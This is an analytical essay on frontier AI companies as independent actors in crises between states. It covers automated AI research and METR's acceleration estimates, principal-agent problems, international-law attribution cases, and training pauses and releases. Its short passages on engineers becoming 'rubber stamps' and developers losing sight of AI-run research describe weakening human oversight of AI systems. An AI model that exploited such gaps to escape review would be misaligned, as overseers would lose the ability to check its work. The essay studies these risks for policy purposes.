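# Private AI developers as actors in crises between states

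## Who controls frontier AI, and what a crisis over it would be

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Governments buy from these companies and test some of their products, but they do not usually decide when a company starts work on a new system or how capable that system should be. This matters most in an AI crisis, a short period in which at least two governments think a decision about AI could lead to conflict or to a lasting shift of power. In such a crisis, a decision that a company makes for its own reasons can change what the governments believe and what they can do.

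### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model starts as a very large set of nearly random numbers. The developer runs text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers in small steps to improve the model's answers. Later, it gives the model tasks and reinforces whatever led to success. One complete pass through this process is called a training run, and the largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips.

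Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help, which is why Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* lists leaked model files among researchers' fears. Deployment means putting a model to use. A developer can release a model to the public, restrict it to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or keep it for its own staff.

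Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The AI writes code, runs experiments and proposes the next experiment. Piper (2026) writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic want AIs to do most of the development while people read the results and review reports.

People usually call the feedback loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for two different things. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses it for any AI development that AI itself accelerates, and the company already saw early signs of this in June 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it only for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human intervention, which nobody claims to have. A foreign official who hears that an American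 company has "reached recursive self-improvement" needs to know which meaning the speaker intended.

Why people fear a runaway takes a little arithmetic. Suppose a developer makes two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in 12 months, and that the better AI halves the time needed for the next block of the same size. The blocks take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and however many of them one adds up, the total never passes 24 months. If each block speeds up the next by only a tenth, the same sum comes to 11 years. If there is no further gain, every block takes 12 months and nothing runs away at all. So a great deal hangs on how much each round of progress speeds up the next, and a doubled pace today doesn't settle that. (In reality something would give out before infinity: chips, data, or the time that experiments take.)

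### How far automation had come by late 2026

Most of the evidence concerns one company. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and added that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. By August, on Anthropic's own numbers, its model Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from end to end under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

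The best source on how fast the models themselves are improving, which neither figure measures, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores and its computing and staffing data, and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express reports that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

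METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but in METR's view they could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the causal argument on trust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 once other companies' models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also got about 1.4, by treating Mythos, which came from a much larger training run, as a one-off jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were never METR's main evidence,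 only the part that escaped redaction. That's fair, but it means outsiders can check only the weaker part of the case. All the scores come from tasks with clear right answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

Until the autumn, Anthropic's published position was that nobody had shown a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Its safety rulebook, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a threshold for such a doubling, which Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. To meet it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress at the baseline pace in one year, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

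In August Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version of the same report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that they had not. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

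So the claim that no sustained doubling has been shown no longer describes Anthropic's view, though it still has some force as a description of what outsiders can verify. The evidence for some speed-up looks solid, but a factor of two is METR's best guess, for one company over one year. A model could also meet the threshold by being able to replace Anthropic's research staff, but Anthropic said its newest released model did not seem close to that.

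METR's data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the trend was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, but a foreign government that tracks only released products would have missed this evidence.

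### The crisis that people fear

Chinese officials, for example, might come to believe that an American developer's AI is close to runaway self-improvement, or American officials might believe the same of a Chinese developer's AI. The belief could be false, and it might start from a stock-market filing, a stolen document, or a remark by an employee who has just resigned.

The officials next ask what would happen if it were. A state whose companies got there first might find the other side's software weaknesses faster, design better weapons and keep pulling ahead indefinitely. A Chinese official could reasonably think this. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

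Officials in a rival state also face time pressure. Today they can see a large data centre and perhaps disrupt it, but interference may no longer work once the developer has finished training and copied the weights to several places, or has set a much stronger AI to defend its networks. If the officials think they can act this month but not next year, waiting starts to look like a choice to give up that chance. They can ask for talks, make threats, try to steal the weights, or take preventive action, meaning sabotage or force to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. They have to choose without knowing how close the developer is, whether its government knows, or whether anyone in the United States could stop the work if asked. The American government sees their preparations and has to guess the reasons for them.

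*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes a version of this as one of four paths the world might take. In its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to interfere with them. Barnett and Scher are not neutral about the alternatives, since they write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt and expects disaster without one.

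They argue that the arrangement is stable only while each side can see the other's projects clearly and is able to disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but both could lapse. The arrangement also calls for an unusual level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the model weights but weak enough for a rival state to observe the projects and damage them.

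Automated research makes the first of those conditions in particular harder to meet. The rival sees less of the progress if it happens in models that a company uses only in-house, and what the rival does see goes out of date faster if each generation arrives sooner than the last. The developer's own government has a milder version of this problem. The Cairo Review lists a training run or capability jump that officials learn about too late among the events that could push Washington towards much tighter control.

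### Four meanings of control

A government in such a crisis wants to know who controls the developer on the other side. Control can mean at least four things: ownership, legal authority to give orders, the practical ability to carry them out, and knowledge of what is going on. One person may have all four in a small firm, but no one person does at a frontier developer.

An AI company's board can have the authority to make a decision but lack the ability to enforce it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as its powers allowed. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was set to return.

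The example in the table is an American developer in late 2026 that rents its computers from a cloud provider, as Anthropic does. Google is a partial exception because it owns both the developer and the cloud.

| | Ownership | Legal authority | Practical ability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Management** | Usually a minority of the shares | Runs the company day to day, under the board | High: directs the staff who hold the weights and start the runs | The best of the four, with gaps |
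| **Board** | None as a body | Can overrule or dismiss management | Indirect: needs managers and staff to comply | Mostly what management reports |
| **Cloud provider** | Sometimes a minority stake | Only what its contracts give it | High over its own computers: can cut off service | Sees the load on its machines and some misuse |
| **US government** | None in the leading developers; President Trump showed interest in stakes in June 2026 | **Disputed** for release and halts | **Disputed**: largely depends on the company and its cloud provider | Limited: rests mainly on voluntary testing |

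The disputed entries come largely from one episode. An executive order of June 2026 let developers voluntarily submit models for government testing before release and rejected any licensing scheme. Yet in the same period the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model, reportedly after Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to a way to bypass its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, it "remains unclear" who had the authority to decide whether such a model should be released, and companies, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised. China's government has more ways to steer its developers, but it may still not know what they are doing.

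Even a company's management may not know how fast its own research is moving (top right-hand entry). Zinner reports that Anthropic first warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact, and added a week later that this had already happened. If that happens, everyone else in the table would learn of the acceleration even later than the company.

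### Acting for someone else

Economists call the difficulty that recurs throughout the table a principal-agent problem. It arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has aims of its own and knows more about the work. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder wants a sound wall at a low price, while the builder wants to be paid and get to the next job, and only the builder sees what goes inside the wall. The homeowner can write a better contract or check the work more often, but both take time or money.

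Shareholders, boards and managers have this relationship with one another in any company. A government has it with a frontier developer whenever the government relies on the company to serve a public purpose, such as keeping a dangerous model out of the wrong hands or staying ahead of a rival without alarming that rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models advanced faster than its safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive's reasoning that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pressed on. That may well be right from the company's position, but a government that had counted on the pledge lost it without having a say in the decision.

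The companies themselves say that they have more information than policymakers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the developers. He defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details would show others how to speed up AI development. This defence is reasonable, but outsiders have no way to check it.

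OpenAI proposes requiring a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. This would give the government more information, but the center could not approve or block a model, so the developer would still decide whether to release it. In the same document, OpenAI says that no single company should set the pace of AI development. The two positions are consistent only if informed governments have some other way to slow a company down.

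Unlike the builder in the homeowner comparison, who agreed to work for the homeowner, an American developer has never agreed to act for the United States outside particular contracts. Anthropic spent part of 2026 in open dispute with the Pentagon over which military uses the company would allow. A rival government may still think a developer is carrying out Washington's instructions when Washington sees it as a supplier that it can't get to cooperate.

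Automation also adds a link at the bottom of the chain, between a company's engineers and the AI systems to which they delegate work. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that engineers who cannot check the output in time can become "rubber stamps". Anthropic similarly told investors that it may lose sight of some of its own processes as Claude takes over more of the research.

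## When a company is an actor in its own right, and when its acts count as the state's

A frontier developer that has never agreed to act for the United States can still alarm Beijing by what it does, but that doesn't mean the United States has acted. A company's ability to change the course of a crisis on its own depends on the facts at the time. Whether its act counts as a state's is a legal question called attribution, for which international law has its own tests.

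### What makes a company a crisis actor

A company is a crisis actor when a decision of its own meets three conditions. The decision changes what the rival government believes or can do. The company can carry it out before its own government has decided anything. And no law, licence or contract requires the company to get a government's approval first.

The conditions apply to each decision separately, so a company can meet them for one model and not for another. An American developer in late 2026 can cut the price of a chatbot without permission, but that decision does not matter to foreign ministries. If the developer publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws, all three conditions probably hold. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could not decide alone who used that model while the order was in force, but it was still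 free to train the next one.

A company is a contractor rather than a crisis actor when it supplies something the government has already decided it wants and is paying for. The same company can be both. If the National Security Agency searches Chinese networks with Mythos, as the press has reported, the government has decided on the search and Anthropic has only supplied the tool. But Anthropic is an actor in its own right when it decides for itself to train a successor to Mythos.

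A proxy, such as a rebel army or hackers paid by a state, pursues its sponsor's aims while the sponsor denies involvement. Proxies make it harder for an honest government to be believed when it says a private company acted without asking it, because a government using the company as a proxy would say the same thing.

State ownership matters less than one might expect. A state-owned firm meets the conditions if its managers can release a model without asking a ministry, while a private firm that has to ask does not. A military unit that disobeys can also matter to the other side and act before anyone in the capital has decided. But a commander who fires without orders has broken a rule, whereas a developer that releases a model early may not have.

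### Four ways an act becomes the state's

The main legal text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001 with a commentary. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat the central ones as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

The commentary starts from the rule that private conduct is not state conduct. International law does not hold a state responsible for everyone with its nationality and every company registered there, although the Commission points out that in theory it could. This is partly to respect "the autonomy of persons acting on their own account". A developer's acts therefore do not count as those of the United States just because the company is American. There must be a further link, and four of the Articles describe the links that matter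 here.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | What it might take with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | Any organ of the state, from a ministry to a provincial court | A government agency runs the model itself |
| **5** | A body that the law empowers to exercise public authority, while it exercises it | A statute lets a developer inspect and shut down other firms' models, and the developer does so |
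| **8** | Anyone acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Officials tell a developer to release a particular model |
| **11** | Anyone whose act the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | The president announces that a release was an act of the United States |

Article 5 can cover private companies, but only for part of what they do. In the Commission's example, the state is responsible for a railway company's use of its police powers, but not for its ticket sales. The law must also specifically grant public authority; permitting an activity as part of general regulation is not enough. On that reading, even a licensing system for frontier models would not make a licensed release an act of the state.

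Under Article 7, the conduct of officials, and of bodies with public powers, counts as the state's even if they exceeded their authority or ignored instructions, provided they acted in their official capacity. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means they had because of it. A state is therefore responsible for a military unit that disobeys orders, but Article 7 does not cover a company that has no public authority.

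The Commission starts from the principle that a corporation is separate from its owner, even when the owner is a state. It cites a dispute in which a state-owned Iranian oil company had seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct it. If a government does use its shares to obtain a particular result, the company's act can be attributed to the state.

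### How much control is enough

Most of the argument over Article 8 concerns the word "control". The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States financed and supplied the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did, including their abuses of civilians.

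The Court refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. It held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, and for attacks on oil installations by operatives whom American agents had paid, instructed and supervised. The contras also depended heavily on American money, but they could have committed their abuses without American control. To win on this point, Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened.

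Thirteen years later, the ICTY (1999), the United Nations war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, found this test too strict. It was hearing the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims. Some of the charges applied only in an international war, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for the government in Belgrade. They proposed a looser test of "overall control". A state has overall control of an armed group if it equips and finances the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military activity, even if there is no evidence that the state ordered each act.

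The tribunal worried that states would otherwise act through others and then disown them. It also reasoned that members of an organised group normally follow its head, so a state that controls the group should answer for its members' acts. In its commentary, the Commission is reserved about this reasoning. It points out that the tribunal was trying an individual and deciding which rules of war applied, whereas Nicaragua's claim had been about a state's responsibility.

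In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice kept to its own test, which required a state to have given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred. Belgrade had supported the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers, but the Court found neither instructions nor effective control for the massacre of more than 7,000 men at Srebrenica. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007) defended the overall control test against the Court. He was not neutral, since he had been one of the judges in Tadić's appeal.

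The dispute matters less for AI companies than it seems, because the ICTY limited its looser test to military and paramilitary groups. For other groups, it too required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. A lawyer for a rival state could reply that a developer also has managers, rules and a chain of command, so the tribunal's reasoning applies to it. That argument has some merit, but to accept it a court would have to go further than either of these two did.

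Suppose the United States had paid for a developer's data centre, bought half its output and sent officials to its weekly planning meetings. Similar involvement with a militia might be enough to establish overall control, but attributing a company's release to the state would still require showing that the officials directed that release.

The International Court of Justice also accepts that a group can count as a state organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state, as an instrument without real autonomy. A company that spends months in open dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models is unlikely to meet this test.

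### The duty to prevent harm

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent an act that is not its own. The Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state isn't responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

The classic statement of the wider duty comes from the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, so it did not need to determine who had laid them. It held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

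In its genocide judgment, the Court said that states must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide, but need not succeed. It found that Belgrade had breached this duty at Srebrenica, even though the massacre was not Belgrade's act, and it gave weight to Belgrade's unusual influence over the Bosnian Serbs. One should be careful about applying a standard for genocide to software, but a government with strong influence over a developer would find it harder to claim that it could do nothing.

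A state might instead plead that it had no legal power to stop the company. Britain tried this after the American Civil War, during which a private shipyard near Liverpool had built the raider *Alabama* for the Confederacy. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva rejected the excuse and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships. The two governments had agreed on the standard of care beforehand, which made the case easier. If the US government knew that a developer was about to cause serious harm abroad, a lack of authority from Congress would be a weak defence.

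But the duty covers only acts contrary to another state's rights. No general treaty forbids a company from training a very capable model, and falling behind in technology is not a legal injury. Attributing the training to the state would not by itself make it unlawful, since, as the Commission repeatedly stresses, an act can be the state's and still be lawful. Even if the United States government had trained the model itself, a frightened rival would still have to identify an obligation that the training breached.

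### What states accepted in outer space

States can agree to take responsibility for more than this, as they have for outer space. In negotiations in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate there, while the United States wanted to allow private companies too. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which allows companies to operate in space but gives each state international responsibility for its "national activities" there, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The state must also authorise and continuously supervise what private bodies do there.

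A state that complains about a private American satellite therefore doesn't have to prove that an official gave an order. Some lawyers read Article VI as making the company's conduct the state's own, while others read it as making the state responsible only for supervising the company and ensuring that it complies with the treaty. On either reading, the complaining state knows which government to approach.

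Nothing comparable exists for AI. A similar clause would spare rival states the hardest question of proof, but a government that signed it would accept responsibility for companies whose research it can't currently observe.

### The Jameson Raid

Companies were causing international crises long before AI. In the 1890s the British South Africa Company governed much of what is now Zimbabwe under a royal charter, with its own police and administrator, Leander Starr Jameson. Its founder, Cecil Rhodes, was also prime minister of the Cape Colony and had gold interests in the Transvaal, a neighbouring republic of Dutch-descended settlers. BSAP, a site on the history of the company's police, dates the first talk of overthrowing the Transvaal government of President Paul Kruger to 1894 and names Rhodes as the plan's main architect.

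On 29 December 1895 Jameson led several hundred mounted men, mostly police, into the Transvaal. He expected British residents to rise against Kruger at the same time, but they did not. In London the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, disowned the raid, and the British high commissioner in Cape Town ordered Jameson back. Jameson rode on and surrendered on 2 January.

The next day Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany sent Kruger a telegram congratulating him on repelling armed invaders without calling on friendly powers. The telegram did not accuse the British government of anything, but it caused fury in Britain. According to *An African Crisis*, a contemporary account, it united Dutch and English opinion in the Cape against Germany. According to the same book, the German foreign minister's speeches and an official White Book showed only months later how far Germany had been contesting Britain's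 claim to supremacy in South Africa. Germany's quarrel with British policy therefore did not depend on who had sent Jameson, and the British public was reacting to a position it did not yet fully know.

The raid clearly mattered to other governments, and it was under way before London had decided anything. The company could recruit police and station them near the border on its own authority, so up to that point it was a crisis actor in the full sense. But it had no right to invade, and a London court convicted and imprisoned Jameson. Once his force crossed the border, it looks more like a unit that disobeyed.

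The modern Articles did not exist in 1895, but applying them shows how strong London's denial would be today. The company exercised public authority under its charter, and the raiders were largely police with the company's horses and rifles. Under Articles 5 and 7, the order to turn back would not have been a complete defence, because a state is responsible for bodies with public powers even when they ignore instructions. Britain's best argument would have been that an invasion was too far removed from policing Rhodesia to be anything but a private act. That is hard to reconcile with the Caire case, though a tribunal might have accepted it.

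Historians still dispute Chamberlain's part in the raid. Before it, his department had given the company the strip of border land from which Jameson set out. The official reason for the transfer was to protect a railway. Zim Field Guide records that Chamberlain proposed the parliamentary committee of inquiry on 28 January 1897. He also sat on the committee, which cleared him.

Timewise Traveller, a popular history site, states flatly that Chamberlain knew of the plan and that the company paid the Transvaal close to £1 million. Neither claim should rest on that source alone. Even if Chamberlain did know, his knowledge would not count as an instruction under Article 8. It would have mattered for the duty to prevent harm, since he would have had weeks to stop the raid.

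### Starlink and Crimea

In 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2023 Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, published an account in which Musk secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast and the drones washed ashore. Kennedy reproduces the passage in *Isaacson’s screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book*.

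Isaacson admitted the error days before the book went on sale, Fortune (2023) reported. The Washington Post had printed an extract, which it later corrected. According to the correction, quoted in The Daily Wire, coverage near Crimea was already off, and when the Ukrainians discovered this and asked Musk to activate it, he refused. Isaacson explained that he had mistakenly thought Musk set the policy that night. According to *Elon Musk biographer admits suggestion SpaceX head blocked Ukraine drone attack was wrong*, Musk later told him that the policy was older and that he had only reaffirmed it.

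Even the corrected versions differ slightly. According to the Post's correction, Musk had disabled the coverage at some earlier point. Musk, quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, says that SpaceX never activated those regions and "did not deactivate anything". Both accounts rely heavily on Musk. Euromaidan Press' *UP* relays a contrary report by the Ukrainian outlet Ukrainska Pravda, whose witnesses described a deliberate switch-off during the attack. The exact sequence remains uncertain, but in every version Musk made the decision. Snopes (2023) read his posts as in effect acknowledging that he had decided to prevent the attack.

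SpaceX met the three conditions more clearly than Rhodes's company did. Its decision mattered a great deal to both armies, and Musk answered the Ukrainian request at once. American sanctions restricted business with Crimea, so he might have needed approval to switch the service on, but he needed none to leave it off. According to the passage that Kennedy reproduces, the Russian ambassador had explicitly told Musk that a Ukrainian attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. If Musk described that conversation accurately, Russia addressed a nuclear warning to a company.

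Musk defended his refusal by saying that SpaceX would otherwise have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Nothing in the public accounts makes the refusal legally an act of the United States. No official is known to have ordered it, and Washington did not owe Ukraine satellite coverage of Crimea.

If Musk had agreed, the answer under the general Articles would have been the same, but Russia would have had a better argument under the Outer Space Treaty, because operating Starlink's satellites is a national activity of the United States. Russia would still have had to show that the treaty covers a choice about coverage on the ground, and that helping Ukraine against an invasion broke some obligation, both of which would have been difficult.

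### Three invented cases

Suppose an American developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, without anyone in government knowing beforehand. Within days, criminals use the model to break into Chinese hospital networks. The release is not an act of the United States, because the developer is not a state organ, exercised no public authority and followed no government instruction, and the government has not adopted the release as its own. It is also not clear that the United States failed in its duty to prevent the release, because that duty depends on the government's knowledge.

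Once officials learn of the attacks, they can't recall the weights, but they have to do what they reasonably can, such as warning the hospitals' government and pursuing any attackers in the United States.

In a variant of the case, the developer had given the model to government testers a month earlier. The testers reported its hacking ability, and officials raised no objection. This looks much worse for the state, and in one dispute similar silence counted against a state. Armed revolutionary guards expelled Americans after the Iranian revolution, and a claims tribunal attributed their acts to Iran partly because the new government must have known of them and had not specifically objected.

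But the guards were doing the work of customs officers and police when the regular authorities had collapsed. A software release is ordinary business, so it does not become the state's act when the government allows it. The testers' report matters under the duty to prevent harm, because the government can no longer say that it didn't know.

If an official had telephoned the developer and told it to release the model before a summit, Article 8 would probably apply. Beijing could not tell from the release itself whether the developer had received such a call.

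In the last case, a developer stops a large training run because its own staff are worried, and a week later the president praises the decision as American leadership. The Commission distinguishes adoption from mere approval or endorsement, so praise alone does not make the halt an act of the United States. Adoption takes something closer to what Iran did in 1979. After private militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, the government endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice treated the militants as agents of Iran from then on.

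A halt breaks no obligation, so there is no breach for which anyone must be held responsible. But China needs to know whether the halt will last. The Commission notes that a state can bind itself by a public undertaking, and cites France's undertaking to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A president's promise that the run would not resume might create an obligation of that kind. If the president only applauded the halt, the developer would remain free to restart, and China would have no legal complaint even if it had paused its own work in return.

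### How far the legal and political answers can differ

A tribunal needs reasonable certainty about who acted and how they were connected to the state, which can take years to establish. The International Court of Justice ruled on Srebrenica 12 years after the massacre. Chamberlain proposed his committee more than a year after the Jameson Raid, whereas the Kaiser sent his telegram the day after Jameson surrendered. Officials in an AI crisis would have to react about as quickly as the Kaiser did. The United States and China could use the incident channel they agreed on in 2026 to ask the other government about an incident, but officials would still have to decide whether to believe the reply.

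The rules of attribution establish responsibility for a wrong, but a government that fears a rival's AI is mostly worried about what that AI will be able to do. If the United States could take over a model next month, a rival would take little comfort in knowing that a private company trained it without orders. Centralization bias, the tendency to see another state's behaviour as more coordinated than it is, would make the rival more likely to see Washington behind the company's acts. Beijing could therefore treat the unordered release as American policy even if, legally, it was not an act of the United States.

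A state can also be legally responsible for an act that the injured state does not hold against it. If an American army unit stole a Chinese developer's weights against orders, the United States would be responsible under Articles 4 and 7 for any breach of China's rights. Chinese leaders might still believe Washington's denial that it ordered the theft and let the matter drop, particularly if Washington returned the weights and punished the unit.

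Whether a company's act legally counts as the state's still affects what a rival may lawfully do. Under the Articles, a state can take countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act, and countermeasures may not involve force. A government that bombed a data centre over a release that no official had ordered could not justify the attack as a countermeasure, even if it sincerely believed the US government was behind the release.

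## Decisions to go on: continued training and release

A developer can alarm a rival state just by continuing a training run it has already started or releasing a model on schedule. Either decision can leave the developer's own government defending a position that no official chose.

### Continued training as an accomplished fact

An accomplished fact, or *fait accompli*, is a change that one side makes before the other can prevent it. The other side must then accept the change or take on the difficulty and risk of reversing it. States usually create one on purpose, for example by occupying an island overnight, but a developer can create one without knowing that anyone objects.

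Suppose Beijing privately tells Washington that it regards a training run as a threat and wants it stopped. American officials have to find out whether the run exists, ask someone competent what it could produce, and bring the responsible cabinet members together. The developer finishes the run on the tenth day, before the cabinet members have met. Washington could have offered at the start to have the run stopped, and China could perhaps have checked this roughly from the data centre's power use. Now Washington can only offer to make the developer delete the weights or lock them away, and nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

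Beijing now has to carry out its threat or drop it, although no American official decided to test it. Washington also has a new model that it must protect from theft and that its own agencies may want to use. Giving up the model becomes harder to defend at home once the money is spent and someone can argue that China will have a similar one within a year.

Training a model is less final than occupying an island, because a model does nothing until someone runs it on chips. The developer could keep it switched off, and the two governments could bargain over whether it stays off.

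Continued training can also strengthen a government's position. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that President Trump has rejected calls to slow down because he thinks slowing down would let China get ahead. While he holds that view, a developer that continues training is doing what the White House wants. Difficulty would arise if a crisis changed his mind and the developer kept to its plans.

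### What two weeks of deliberation cost

METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of how far AI advances while officials deliberate. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Several estimates from mid-2026, including Anthropic's, put its doubling time at about four months, or 122 days. If that growth is steady, the horizon after *t* days is 2^(*st*/122) times as long as before, where *s* is the speed of research compared with today.

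| Deliberation | Research at today's speed | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | 1.08 times | 1.17 times | 1.49 times |
| **60 days** | 1.4 times | 2 times | 5.5 times |
| **90 days** | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 13 times |

The horizon would therefore grow by only about 8% during 14 days of deliberation at today's speed, from 16 hours to a little over 17. If research ran five times as fast, it would grow by about 49%, to nearly 24 hours. At that speed, officials who spent three months on ordinary diplomacy would end up negotiating about a model that no longer resembles the newest one.

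The calculation assumes that the trend continues smoothly and that research at five times the speed shortens the doubling time by the same factor. The second assumption is doubtful, since experiments still need chips and time. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Progress inside a company also comes in steps, so a given fortnight may bring a new model or nothing.

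No one has shown a fivefold speed-up either. METR's best guess for Anthropic was a factor of about two. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). But he thinks AI could help find improvements in the training process as early as 2027.

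Officials could not detect an 8% change, or probably even a 49% one, with any existing measure. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs many tasks that are long enough for the model to fail. The best models now complete most of its tasks, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Writing new tasks that take a skilled person several weeks, and paying people to attempt them, is slow and expensive.

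Pachocki has proposed another measure, perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. But Exame points out that each developer uses different data, so two companies' perplexity figures are not directly comparable.

### Breaking a pause that the government has promised

Continued training does a different kind of damage if the government has already promised a rival that its developers will pause. Keeping that promise depends on companies that did not make it. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping to the pause, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. In reality the developers would watch one another, so if one broke the pause, the rest could follow.

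A developer could also keep to the wording of a pause and still defeat its purpose. Training on tasks after pre-training, the first stage, also makes a model more capable, and Exame notes that a measure taken right after pre-training may miss these gains entirely. If a government promised only "no new pre-training runs", its developers could come out of the pause with much better models without breaking the agreement, so the promise would be unlikely to reassure the rival.

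Developers could also keep using their existing models for research during such a pause. They could design the next run, clean its data and test ideas on small models, then start from a better position when the pause ended. To prevent this, the two governments would have to agree on limits to research inside the companies, and that research is much harder to observe than a large training run.

### Release, and why published weights cannot come back

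Releasing a model forces a government to act because it gives many people a capability on the same day. If the model finds software flaws, ministries have to protect their networks at once and explain to allies why nobody warned them. If the government had been trying to keep the capability from a rival, or to offer access as part of a bargain, it has less to withhold after the release.

How much a developer can undo after a release depends on what it has released. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights and users send requests to its computers, so it can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. But it can't take back what users have already obtained, such as a list of flaws in a power company's software. Users may also have saved enough of the model's answers to train a weaker imitation, a process the industry calls distillation.

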